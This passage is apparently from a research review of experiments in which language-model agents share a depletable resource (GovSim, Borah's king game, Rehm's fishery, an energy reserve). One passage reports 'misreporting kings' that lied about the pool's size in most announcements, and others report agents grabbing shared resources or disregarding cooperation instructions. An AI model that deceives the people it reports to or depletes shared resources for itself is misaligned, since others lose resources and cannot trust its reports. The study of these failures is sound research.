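This makes the kings' behaviour odd even for selfish players. Suppose the peasants take $15 each and leave $75. A king that takes $15 earns $20 that round, and the pool refills. A king that takes all $75 earns $25 and ends the game, so it gains $5 once but gives up as many as eleven more rounds at $20 if the peasants keep holding back. GPT-4o-mini's kings took about 96% of what remained in the first round, although none of their peasants had taken more than an equal share. The whole group earned $42 on average, compared with $1,032 under equal power. Yet when Borah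 asked the six models directly whether a quick grab or a sustainable strategy pays more over several rounds, each answered at least 92% of the questions correctly.

Borah concludes that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the pool. Across the eleven models, pools collapsed sooner when the dominant agent took a larger fraction of what the others had left (a correlation of −0.86). But this fraction can make a king look responsible for damage that the peasants did. If three peasants take $30 each and only $30 remains, a king that takes it has taken 100% of what was left, but no more than each peasant took. This matters for o4-mini, whose peasants took more than an equal share in every decision. The presence of a dominant agent may also change how the others behave. GPT-4o-mini's agents never took more than an equal share when all had equal power, but as workers under a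 boss they did so in 59% of their decisions.

The misreporting kings lied in 108 of their 115 announcements across the six models' games, although GPT-4o and o3 account for most of these because their pools lasted longer. Five of the six models usually understated the size of the pool. Understating it persuades peasants to take less, which leaves more for the king but can also protect the pool. GPT-4o lied in all 40 of its rounds, and its pool still survived in three of five runs. To tell a selfish lie from a protective one, we have to look at what the king did with the money the peasants left.

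Borah based the game on a 2011 experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker with human volunteers, and reports that GPT-4o's kings behaved most like the human ones. But according to the table, human kings took an average of $18.16 from pools in which the peasants had left $13.41, and GPT-4o-mini's kings took $72.60 out of $15.20. Kings can't take more than the pool holds, so at least one column must have the wrong label. The comparison is also limited because the humans played only once and had no future rounds to protect.

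Borah varied power but always used a pool that could collapse, so no version of the game tests sharing alone. The final round comes close, because nothing the king leaves can regrow for later use. In the surviving runs that Borah illustrates, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last. Their early restraint kept the pool from collapsing for everyone, but they stopped holding back once restraint no longer brought them future income. Two human readers had classed most of the sampled explanations from GPT-4o kings as concerned with the group's welfare.

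## Do language-model agents keep the resource alive?

Borah's pool of money is a variation on the lake in GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues built in 2024 to see whether groups of language models would sustain a shared resource. Most of the models they tested did not, and many emptied the lake in the first month. Several newer models have done better. But results change so much with the wording of the task that a single survival rate is weak evidence of how a model treats shared resources in general.

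### A month in GovSim

The five agents are copies of one model. Each has a name (John, Kate, Jack, Emma or Luke), a written explanation of the rules and a list of its own memories. At the start of each month, every agent reads how much of the resource is left, reasons step by step and privately states how much it wants to catch. If the requests add up to more than what is left, the program hands out the resource at random, one unit at a time, until it runs out.

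A "mayor" then announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it as a group. Afterwards, each agent notes anything it needs to remember for planning, and the remaining stock doubles.

Piatti and colleagues used the same mathematics in three scenarios. In the fishery, the agents catch fish. In the pasture, they are shepherds on 100 hectares of grass, and each flock eats one hectare a month. In the pollution scenario, they own factories on a river, and each pallet of widgets pollutes 1% of the water.

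The agents don't know when the game will end. The fishery instructions tell them to optimise their income "in the long run over many months" and don't mention that the program stops after twelve. Backward induction from a known last month therefore can't explain a collapse in January. A lake that lasts until December also hasn't been tested against agents who know it is the last month and have no reason to leave any fish.

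### Most models emptied the lake at once

The paper reports testing fifteen models, although its tables list sixteen. Each model played each story five times. Seven of the sixteen (all three sizes of Llama 2, both sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Haiku) used up the whole resource in the first month of every run. Their average gain was exactly 20 units per agent, which is what five agents get if they take all 100 units at once. Four more models sometimes lasted a little longer but never a full year. The other five lasted the full year at least once.

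| Model | Fishery, runs survived of 5 | Pasture, of 5 | Pollution, of 5 | Survival rate over all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.7% |

A gain of 20 can come from a misplaced idea of fairness as well as from greed. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) ran the fishery with GPT-4o-mini, and all five agents ended up with exactly 20 tonnes in every run. If they had asked for more, the random hand-out would almost certainly have left some with more than others, so each agent seems to have asked for a fifth of the lake. That is an equal share of all the fish, but the lake can only sustain a harvest of 10 tonnes per agent, which is an equal share of the regrowth.

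These models are also at a disadvantage because the first discussion comes after the first harvest. A group that empties the lake in January never gets to use what it learns by talking, so its score depends on the one harvest decision that each of the five copies of the model made separately.

Curvo and colleagues put one copy of GPT-4o-mini in a group with four copies of DeepSeek-V3, a larger model that fishes carefully. The GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month, but enough fish remained for a second. After the discussion, it cut its catch to a sustainable level, and the fish lasted all year in every run.

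### The same arithmetic in different stories

GPT-4-turbo kept the lake alive in all five fishery runs but ruined the pasture after two months in all five pasture runs, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because the agents only have to think about fish, whereas the other stories involve two quantities, such as grass and sheep. But the pasture and river stories both have two quantities, so this doesn't explain why Claude 3 Opus saved the pasture in four runs out of five but never saved the river.

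Curvo and colleagues found an even larger effect with a fourth story, in which five housemates have to take out trash before it makes their house unlivable. The story has the same mathematical structure as the fishery. Of the eleven models tested in both, three survived every run of the fishery and eight survived every run of the trash story. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in a month but kept the house habitable all year.

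They connect the improvement with loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. They also noticed that the housemates discussed taking turns, which the fishers never did, and suggest that models learned this from how people share chores. The improvement could also come from a tendency to answer with large numbers. A large number does harm in the fishery but helps in the house, where it means removing more trash, so a model with this tendency would fail the first test and pass the second without any greater tendency to cooperate. A version in which agents state how much trash to leave behind would help distinguish these explanations.

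Translation made less difference. With the instructions in Japanese, DeepSeek-V3 still lasted twelve months and GPT-4o-mini still lasted one, while GPT-4o lasted eleven instead of twelve. But DeepSeek-V3 caught much less, 86 tonnes per agent compared with 119 in English.

Even the example in the rules may influence the agents. The fishery instructions explain regrowth with an example in which five fishermen catch 30 tonnes between them, or 6 each. GPT-4o's agents averaged just under 6 tonnes a month over the year, when they could have taken 10. This may be a coincidence, or the agents may have followed the example. Changing the 30 to 45 would be an easy way to test this.

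### What talking changed

To measure the value of discussion, Piatti and colleagues switched it off for the four models that had survived more than 10% of their runs. The paper's introduction reports that communication reduced overuse by 21%, and a later passage gives 22%, both meaning percentage points. In the appendix figures, averaged over the four models and three stories, overuse nearly doubled without discussion, from about 24% of harvests to 45%.

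The effect on survival was much weaker. Without discussion, the resource lasted about one month less on average and each agent gained about 4 fewer units, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the fishery, all four models kept the resource alive at least as long without discussion as with it. Removing discussion did more harm in the other stories. GPT-4o's river lasted 9.2 months on average with discussion and 2.4 without, and Claude 3 Opus's pasture lasted 10.2 months with discussion and 2.3 without.

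The choice of models probably exaggerates the benefit of discussion somewhat. Piatti and colleagues picked these four because they had done well with discussion. Some of that success will have been luck, so a second set of runs without discussion would tend to look worse even if discussion made no difference. Repeating the runs with discussion as well would remove this bias.

GPT-4-turbo also sorted the agents' remarks into categories. According to the paper's introduction, 62% of the dialogue was negotiation, which covers persuasion, disagreement and attempts to reach a consensus. The main text gives 54%, but the appendix figures average 62%. One of the researchers checked 100 remarks and agreed with the model's finer labels 72% of the time, so both figures are approximate. About 1% of remarks excused an agent's behaviour or punished another's. In most conversations, the agents agreed on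 a catch limit at or below the sustainable one.

An agreed limit could help because the agents may treat it as a promise, or because it may put the right number into each agent's memory, where the agent reads it again before the next harvest. Switching off the discussion removes both effects. An experimenter could separate them by writing "10 tonnes each is sustainable" into the agents' memories without letting them talk. *Theory of Scene* instead removes the discussion but still shows each agent what the others took, so the agents can react to overfishing but can't complain about it.

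### Newer models

The GovSim scores from 2024 are now out of date. The first rerun, by Curvo and colleagues, covered only the fishery, with three runs per model. The eight models tested in both studies each had the same pass or fail result as before. Among the newly tested models, DeepSeek-V3 came within a tonne of the maximum of 120 tonnes per agent, while GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen models failed.

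GPT-4o-mini doesn't fail in every similar game. In the version of Borah's game where all agents have equal power, it kept the pool alive in all five runs. Those agents also earned money from what they left in the pool, so they gave up less by holding back.

Recent papers don't always test recent models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, runs GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B in GovSim to study how relationships between agents affect a group. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) is more informative about newer models because it runs eight of them in a modified fishery. Rehm mainly studies agents that write their own laws, but he also ran groups that could only fish and talk.

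His lake follows GovSim's rules, except that every agent needs 7 tonnes a month to stay in the game. An agent that catches less has to make up the shortfall from its savings, and if it can't, it leaves for good. The five agents need 35 tonnes a month in total and the lake can supply 50, so all of them can stay in. In a harder version, the capacity shrinks to 65 tonnes, and the agents can all last the year only if they save during the good months. The table shows results for the groups without laws, with five runs per model in each version.

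| Model | Lake lasted 12 months | Lake lasted 12 months and no agent starved | Average months played | Shrinking lake lasted 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2.6 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 11.0 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10.0 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 12.0 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 12.0 | 3 of 5 |
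| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 11.8 | 0 of 5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 8.4 | 0 of 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 12.0 | 5 of 5 |

The stable lake lasted in 72.5% of all runs, but this isn't directly comparable with GovSim's survival rates, because the need for 7 tonnes a month gives each agent a target that happens to be safe. GPT-5.4 Mini's groups harvested exactly 70% of the maximum in every run, with no inequality, which is the result when five agents each take 7 tonnes every month. The stable lake can sustain that combined catch of 35 tonnes, but the shrinking lake can regrow at most 32.5 tonnes a month once it reaches its smallest size. All five of GPT-5.4 Mini's groups ran out of fish there in the eighth month.

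Agents can also starve while the lake survives. Mistral Large 3 never let the stable lake decline, yet in every run some of its agents starved, and on average only 1.6 of the five were left at the end. The group never took more than 50 tonnes in a month, so the lake was full again each time. Each agent lost also reduces the demand on the lake, much as the beam in the 2017 orchard reduced the number of pickers.

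Rehm's results don't settle whether the strongest current models can solve GovSim. The Claude and GPT models he used were not their developers' most capable, and these runs did not use extended reasoning. A stronger model would probably do better arithmetic, but it is less certain that it would cooperate better. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point to public-goods and coordination experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably improve cooperation.

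### Strategies written in advance

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* has each model write a complete strategy before play begins, because asking a model for a decision every month becomes expensive with hundreds of agents. The model describes the strategy in words, then turns it into a short program that plays all 20 rounds without consulting the model again. Half the prompts use words such as "altruistic" and are for a strategy that puts the group first, while the other half are for one that puts the agent first. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies of each type for each of three games.

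In the common-pool game, n players share a stock S. Each round, a restrained player takes S/(2n) and an intensive one takes S/n. If everyone is restrained, half the stock remains and it grows back in full. If everyone is intensive, nothing remains. The harm done by a single intensive player depends on the size of the group. Starting from a full stock, one intensive player in a group of four reduces the next round's stock to about 84% of capacity, while one in a group of 64 reduces it only to about 99%. The intensive player takes twice as much as a restrained one in both cases, but in the larger group its choice has little effect on the stock.

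The researchers first mixed the two types of strategy in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They scored each group from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best. Groups with only group-minded strategies from Claude or GPT did well at every size. Gemini's strategies did well in any mixture with four players, but with 64 players, even a group with only group-minded strategies reached just 50%.

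Claude Haiku 4.5 is also the model that destroyed Rehm's stable lake in all five runs without laws. When it is prompted to put the group first and can plan the whole game in advance, it writes strategies that sustain the resource. Its failure in the lake therefore doesn't come from a general inability to play this kind of game, but the two games differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

A second experiment modelled what might happen if users copied whatever seemed to work. Each of 512 simulated users started with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. After playing in several groups, each user looked at another user's payoff, and the higher it was, the more likely they were to switch to that user's model and attitude. Each of 100 simulations repeated this process for 2,000 generations. When users played in groups of four, the final score in the common-pool game averaged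 91%, and 56% of users had the group-minded attitude. In groups of 64, the score was 15%, and 19% of users were group-minded.

Small groups probably did better because some of them had only restrained players, who earned enough that others copied them. A group of 64 almost always includes some intensive players, who earn more than their restrained neighbours while the stock falls for everyone.

These numbers depend on the assumptions about imitation. Users in the simulation care only about payoffs, can switch freely and have no brand loyalty, and the outcome is sensitive to how strongly payoffs influence their choices. The players also can't talk or tell who overharvested. The researchers present the results as signs of risk, not forecasts. The selfish strategies came from prompts that asked for them, so the results don't show that models become selfish by themselves.

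The information a strategy responds to may matter as much as the attitude behind it. In the common-pool game, the programs seemed to respond mainly to the remaining stock and less to what the other players had done. The countries in Levhari and Mirman's fishing model respond only to the stock, and they overharvest even though they plan ahead. Threats to retaliate could reduce overharvesting, but a program that ignores the other players' behaviour can't make them.

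### Few runs and a familiar story

A complete GovSim run cost about $20 with Claude 3 Opus and about $30 with GPT-4 in 2024, which helps to explain why most studies use only three or five runs. A model that keeps the lake alive only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five of five independent runs about once in 20 attempts. With three runs, a model with a true rate of 37% would succeed in all of them equally often. The order of the top three models in the 2024 results depends on a one-run difference between first and second place and another between second and third.

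The runs may not be independent. Piatti and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to zero. The model then picks the most likely next word each time, so a new run is often nearly a copy of the previous one. Some randomness remained, because the companies' servers don't always give identical answers. But five runs that end in the same collapse mainly show what the model's most likely answers lead to. They give little evidence of how often it would behave differently under ordinary settings.

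Low temperature also makes the five agents more alike. They share a model, and in the first month their instructions differ only in the agents' names. If all five answer "10 tonnes", this looks like coordination, but each may only have given the model's most common answer.

Researchers also interpret GovSim's ambiguous formula for overuse differently. Rehm compares each catch with the whole group's limit. By that standard, overuse almost never occurred in his runs, even in groups that destroyed the lake, so he instead counted the months in which the group's total catch exceeded the limit. Curvo and colleagues report 100% overuse for GPT-4o-mini's agents, which took 20 tonnes each, so their software evidently compares each catch with an equal share of the limit.

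Language models have almost certainly read about the tragedy of the commons, and newer ones may have read about GovSim itself, since the paper and its code are public. Reading about the tragedy has not been enough to prevent it. Models that had surely read Hardin's example of a shared pasture still ruined a simulated one in the first month, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out after GovSim, also failed. The more serious doubt is about models that pass, because the paper states that five fishermen can sustainably catch 10 tonnes each, and a model could repeat that number without working anything out.

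Changing the numbers would test for memorised answers if it made the remembered answer a bad one. If the lake holds only 60 tonnes, five agents can safely take 6 each. A group that remembers "10 each" leaves 10 tonnes in the first month, which double to 20, and it empties the lake in the second. Rehm's shrinking lake is a similar test, because a catch that was safe in January is too large later in the year. Among the groups without laws, only two of his eight models kept that lake alive in any run. Memorised answers need not be the reason, because the shrinking lake is also a harder problem.

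## Do language-model agents overharvest from lack of foresight or from their goals?

At least four things could explain why most of GovSim's groups used up their shared resource. An agent may be unable to work out how its harvest affects the stock. It may know, but give later rewards little weight. It may expect the others to take whatever it leaves. Or it may be following instructions to look after itself. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* warns more generally that agents can serve their own users competently and still produce poor results for the group.

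Each reason calls for a different remedy and predicts different behaviour when a researcher changes the game.

| Why the agent overharvests | If the prompt states the safe limit | If it has the resource to itself | If it knows that its partners will hold back | If its instructions are to maximise the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can't work out the effect | Holds back | Overharvests | Overharvests | Overharvests |
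| It gives the future little weight | No change | Overharvests only if very impatient | Overharvests | Probably still overharvests |
| It expects others to grab | No change | Holds back | Holds back | May still overharvest |
| It serves itself | No change | Holds back | Overharvests if that pays | Holds back |

In the lake where fish double each month, an agent fishing alone would have reason to empty the lake only if it were very impatient. It would have to value a tonne next month at less than half a tonne now. An agent that wants the best for the group may still overharvest if it expects the others to take any fish it leaves.

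Several of these reasons can apply at once. A model may lack foresight because it cannot do the calculation, or because it can but doesn't unless asked.

### GovSim's skill tests

Piatti and colleagues blame most collapses on lack of foresight, and they tested the models' skills outside the game. For each of the three stories, every model answered four kinds of question, each repeated 150 times with different numbers:

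- Predict next month's stock if every agent takes a given amount.
- Choose how much to take this month. Any sustainable amount counts as correct.
- Work out the most that each agent can take without shrinking the stock, assuming that all take the same.
- Work out the same limit without that assumption in the question.

Models that scored well on these questions also kept the resource alive for longer. Linear fits to the scores explain 69%, 92%, 76% and 82% of the variance in survival time, in the order of the list. The paper's introduction gives a correlation of 0.83 between survival time and the ability to form beliefs about other agents, the last item on the list. That number appears to be the share of variance explained, which the main text gives as 0.82, so the correlation would be about 0.91.

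The description also overstates what the test measures. The question omits the sentence about equal catches but doesn't have the model predict what the other agents will do, so a model that expected its neighbours to take everything couldn't show it. The test therefore measures whether a model can work out the limit with less help, not whether fear of the others causes overharvesting.

The question that asks the model to choose an amount has the closest relationship with survival, 92%. This is expected because the question is almost a one-month version of the game, and the relationship doesn't explain why a model chooses badly. A further weakness of comparing models is that more capable ones tend to be better at arithmetic, following instructions and planning, so any of these could be what keeps the resource from running out.

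Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B could usually work out the safe limit when asked for it, but mostly didn't use it when deciding how much to take. Claude 3 Opus got the river limit right in 99% of the questions without the assumption, yet its agents ruined the river in the first month of all five runs. When asked to choose an amount, it made a sustainable choice only 10% of the time. Llama-3-70B got the fishery limit right 76% of the time but made a sustainable choice only 4% of the time.

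That doesn't rule out a lack of foresight. Llama-3-70B could calculate a safe catch, but it predicted next month's fish stock correctly in only 16% of the questions, so it was poor at foreseeing the effects of an unsafe catch. Claude 3 Opus scored 11% on the same question about the river, though the marking may be wrong. The question is how polluted the river will be, but the printed formula for the correct answer gives the share of clean water.

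### Does universalization add morality or arithmetic?

Piatti and colleagues then tried to supply the missing foresight with a prompt based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. The program adds a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a certain amount, which the program fills in. The formula printed in the paper gives the limit for the whole group, but the agents evidently saw an equal share of it, since in one model's fishery runs every agent ended the year with exactly 120 tonnes, or 10 a month.

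The prompt increased average survival time by 4 months, each agent's gain by 29 units, and efficiency by 24 percentage points, excluding two cases where the resource already lasted all year. Across all 14 models that received the prompt, the survival rate rose from about 8% to 37%. The table compares three models' skills with their results in the game.

| Model and story | Correct limit, no assumption given | Sustainable choice | Runs survived of 5, ordinary game | Runs survived of 5, with the prompt |
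|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, fishery | 3% | 0% | 0 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, pasture | 0% | 0% | 0 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, river | 21% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3-70B, fishery | 76% | 4% | 0 | 5 |
| Llama-3-70B, pasture | 65% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3-70B, river | 97% | 3% | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, fishery | 100% | 53% | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, pasture | 93% | 27% | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, river | 73% | 9% | 2 | 5 |

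The prompt gave Claude 3 Haiku the fishery limit, which it could hardly ever calculate by itself. Llama-3-70B could usually do the calculation for the river, but the prompt still increased its surviving runs from zero to five. For that model, seeing the answer when it made its choice must have mattered.

The sentence is a prediction with little moral content. It includes no claim that overharvesting is wrong and no request to care about anyone. *Theory of Scene* leaves the prompt out because, according to its description of the game, the prompt would supply the reasoning that a coordination method is supposed to produce. An agent that already understood the lake and had decided to overharvest anyway would learn nothing new from the sentence, so the improvement is evidence that many of these agents were not knowingly greedy.

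But the prompt could have worked in other ways. Language models tend to treat a number in their instructions as a recommendation, and the word "everyone" suggests an equal share. Three changes to the prompt would help separate these effects. One group of agents could read only that the stock will fall if the total catch exceeds 50 tonnes, which gives the calculation without the moral framing. A second could read only the question of what would happen if everyone took as much, with no number. A third could read a wrong limit, such as 15 tonnes each, to test whether agents obey the number without checking it.

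GovSim's most direct test of goals gave less clear results. Four copies of GPT-4o that cared about their village lived together for three months, and then a newcomer joined whose instructions said that it wanted to make money and didn't care whether any fish were left. The resource survived in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 of 15 in the ordinary game. The lake survived every time, but the pasture and the river never did. Changing the goals can do harm even when the model's skills stay the same, but the newcomer also hadn't seen the group's first three months, so its goals were not the only difference.

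### An energy reserve with a measurable limit

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed their energy game to compare language models with self-interested agents whose behavior is calculated. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 share a reserve that holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. Each agent both generates and uses electricity. It has 7.25 kWh to spare during the day and needs 10 kWh at night, though it can cut that need by up to 3 kWh.

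During the day, an agent stores its surplus in its own battery or contributes it to the reserve. At night, it decides how much demand to switch off, uses its battery, and requests more from the reserve. If the requests exceed the reserve, each agent gets the same fraction of its request, and the public grid supplies the rest at a high cost. Once the batteries' initial charge runs out, the four agents are together 11 kWh short each night.

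The reserve regrows logistically, fastest when it is half full, and heavy use slightly wears down its capacity. Only the regrowth rate varied in the main series. Peak regrowth was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh per round, so the demand of 11 kWh was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the peak. Each model played ten runs of 24 rounds in each of these conditions, plus ten with faster regrowth and higher demand and ten with greater reasoning effort, for a total of 180 runs across all models.

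The agents are told to keep their own electricity supply running for as long as the game lasts. They don't know how long that is, can't communicate and never see what the others take. Each round, they see the reserve's level, its condition and how much it is expected to regrow.

To measure depletion, the study uses the reserve gap. In each round, it takes the shortfall below the half-full mark as a fraction of that mark, counts a reserve above the mark as zero, and then averages over all rounds:

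reserve gap = (1/T) Σ max(0, M − S) / M.

S is the reserve's level at the end of the night, and M is half the current capacity. A gap of 0.5 can mean that the reserve was empty for half the game or that it stayed at a quarter of capacity throughout.

| Condition | Demand relative to peak regrowth | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 0.8 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
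| Demand equals peak regrowth | 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Scarcity | 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| Higher scarcity | 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |
| Fast regrowth, higher demand | 1.2 | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.717 |
| Higher scarcity, more reasoning | 1.2 | 0.463 | 0.102 | 0.581 |

The gap rose sharply at the threshold. For each model, all ten runs at 1.1 had a larger gap than any of the ten at 1.0. At 1.2 with low reasoning effort, 29 of the 30 groups practically emptied the reserve, on average between rounds 14 and 20. More than 93% of the electricity that agents had to take from the grid came in the second half of the game.

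At 1.2, demand exceeded peak regrowth by 1.83 kWh. Ignoring the small loss of capacity, the agents could have closed this gap if each had switched off only about 0.46 kWh per night, but none of the three models did this reliably. The two conditions without scarcity show that the agents don't drain every reserve they are given. However, those conditions aren't evidence of restraint, because an agent that ignored the reserve and covered its own needs would also leave it healthy there.

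### Would selfish agents have done the same?

For comparison, the researchers calculated what a social planner and self-interested users would do. Both calculations count a kWh from the grid as twice as bad as a kWh switched off, and both use fixed fractions for how much to contribute, switch off and request. The planner picks one set of fractions for all four agents. In the self-interested case, called open access, each agent picks its best response to the others, and the researchers looked for a point where no agent would gain much by changing its fractions.

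At a discount factor of 0.95, the calculated reserve gap is zero in every condition, even for self-interested agents. At 0.90, self-interested agents deplete the reserve, with gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 under the two levels of scarcity in the main series. Grok's gaps are close to these, at 0.355 and 0.576. GPT's gaps fall between those calculated for discount factors of 0.91 and 0.92, and Gemini's fall between those for 0.90 and 0.91.

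A difference of 0.05 in the discount factor compounds over rounds. With a factor of 0.95, a loss ten rounds away counts for 60% as much as the same loss now, and with 0.90 it counts for 35%. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behave like impatient optimisers. They don't claim to have measured a discount rate inside the models, and they name limited planning, partial understanding of regrowth and failure to coordinate as other possible causes.

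The comparison weakens one version of the goals explanation. Instructions to look after yourself don't by themselves lead to ruin here, because a patient, well-informed agent with that goal would keep the reserve healthy. But the calculated agents know the regrowth rule exactly, and the language models don't. According to the prompt, more energy flows in when the reserve has room and none when it is full. The prompt omits that the inflow also falls as the reserve runs low, so an agent could reasonably conclude that an emptier reserve refills faster.

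The prompt also includes a correct warning that heavy use reduces the reserve's capacity, but the average capacity loss was at most about 7 of 60 kWh, while the loss of regrowth destroyed the supply. Agents see the expected inflow each round but get no history, so they can't watch it fall. Missing information may therefore explain some of what looks like poor foresight.

Grok's results may have an even simpler explanation than impatience, which is that each agent stores all its surplus, switches nothing off while the reserve lasts, and requests exactly what it still needs. If all four agents follow this rule, the study's equations give reserve gaps of about 0.36 and 0.58 under the two levels of scarcity and 0.72 with fast regrowth. Grok's averages were 0.355, 0.576 and 0.717. The rule also empties the reserve in round 14 at higher scarcity, and Grok's groups emptied it in round 14.3 on average.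 This calculation is not in the paper. Other behaviour could produce the same averages, but the close match in all three conditions supports this explanation.

A discount factor of 0.90 fits less well. With fast regrowth, self-interested agents with that factor have a gap of 0.193, far below the gaps of all three models. For discounting to explain those gaps, the models would have to be much less patient with fast regrowth than in the main series. An agent that requests whatever it needs tonight behaves the same way in both conditions, without any discount factor or belief about its partners.

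An agent might follow the rule because it didn't think about later rounds, or because it took literally the instruction to keep demand served each round. After the reserve ran out, Grok's agents must have switched off about 2 kWh each per night, since the grid supplied only about a quarter of the shortfall. So they were able to cut demand once the shortage arrived. This is consistent with poor foresight, but a selfish agent would do the same, because switching something off is worse for it than drawing on the shared reserve but better than buying from the grid.

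### When more reasoning helps

If agents overharvest because they don't think ahead, more reasoning should help. At higher scarcity, greater reasoning effort cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance. The prompt, objective and partners stayed the same, so Gemini's earlier failure can't have followed from its instructions alone. GPT's gap rose from 0.394 to 0.463, which may be due to chance, and Grok's hardly changed. Each company defines its own effort settings, so the three models may not have done equal amounts of extra reasoning. Even with more effort, the average reserve fell below half full for all three.

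Rehm also ran some groups with extended reasoning. In one of his fishing games, the average run length ranged from 2.8 rounds with Qwen 3.5 Flash to 10.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reasoning didn't guarantee survival there, though these figures alone don't show whether it helped.

Reasoning models cooperated less in a game without a stock to deplete. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had seven copies of a model play a public-goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a common project. The program multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the total equally, regardless of who contributed. Each round, agents also choose between a group whose members can pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option.

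Models without special training in reasoning contributed on average between 13.7 (GPT-4o) and 18.7 tokens (Llama-3.3-70B), while OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2. The prompts didn't set a goal, but o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

That explanation is correct for a single round, which is why this game differs from a harvest game. If all seven agents are in the same group, each contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the agent that contributed it. Apart from how the others may react, a contribution in round three doesn't affect what is available in round four. Better reasoning can therefore lead a selfish agent to free-ride here, while in the energy game it can lead the same agent to hold back because it will need the reserve later. Piedrahita and colleagues describe contributing to a common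 good as the inverse of taking from one.

The main comparison is also between different models, which differ in more than reasoning. The one model tested at three levels of effort, o3-mini, contributed more as effort rose: 9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The last figure comes from a single run, so the trend may not hold, but it goes against the claim that more reasoning makes a model less cooperative. The high-effort agents earned only 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone. They gave almost as many punishments as rewards, while every other model's agents used a higher proportion of rewards, and each punishment took three tokens from its target.

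Sometimes models fail to help even when they lose nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found that some models disregarded the group's result despite explicit instructions to cooperate, and that more capable models sometimes cooperated less. The paper separated competence from willingness. Models that understood the task but didn't help improved when they received a tiny reward for helping, while those that struggled to carry out the task improved with an explicit procedure.

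This is good evidence that a lack of foresight can't fully explain such failures in language models in general, since free help requires no sacrifice now for a benefit later. How far this applies to harvest games is less certain, because restraint there does mean giving something up. Yadav and colleagues also call many of the failures deliberate, based on the agents' private reasoning, in which some treated the task as a competition. What a model writes before it acts is useful evidence of its motive, but it may not be what caused the action.

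In the harvest games, the best-supported explanation so far is that agents overharvest because they fail to apply foresight. The universalization prompt saved many groups without giving agents a new goal, and more effort saved most of Gemini's reserve. Borah also attributes most of GovSim's failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences, and cites a 2025 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences sustained a shared resource better than short-sighted ones. But none of these experiments measured what agents expected from one another, so it remains almost untested whether agents overharvest because they fear that others will.

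### A design that could tell the causes apart

The energy game at higher scarcity would be a good starting point, because its benchmarks already exist. A researcher could change four things independently:

- **Information.** Half of the groups read the full regrowth rule and the safe limit for their total request. The other half read the present prompt.
- **Partners.** An agent plays with three copies of itself, alone with a reserve a quarter of the size, or with three simple programs. The prompt truthfully says that each program switches off half a kWh per night, which isn't quite enough to save the reserve unless the fourth agent also cuts a little.
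- **Objective.** The instructions ask the agent to protect its own supply or the supply of all four.
- **Chance of ending.** The prompt states that the game has either a 5% or a 10% chance of ending after each round.

The last change would test patience without guessing at a discount factor, since a 5% chance of the game ending acts like a discount factor of 0.95 and a 10% chance like 0.90. According to the open-access calculation, well-informed selfish agents should preserve the reserve at 5% and drain it at 10%. Agents that only cover tonight's needs would behave the same way at both levels.

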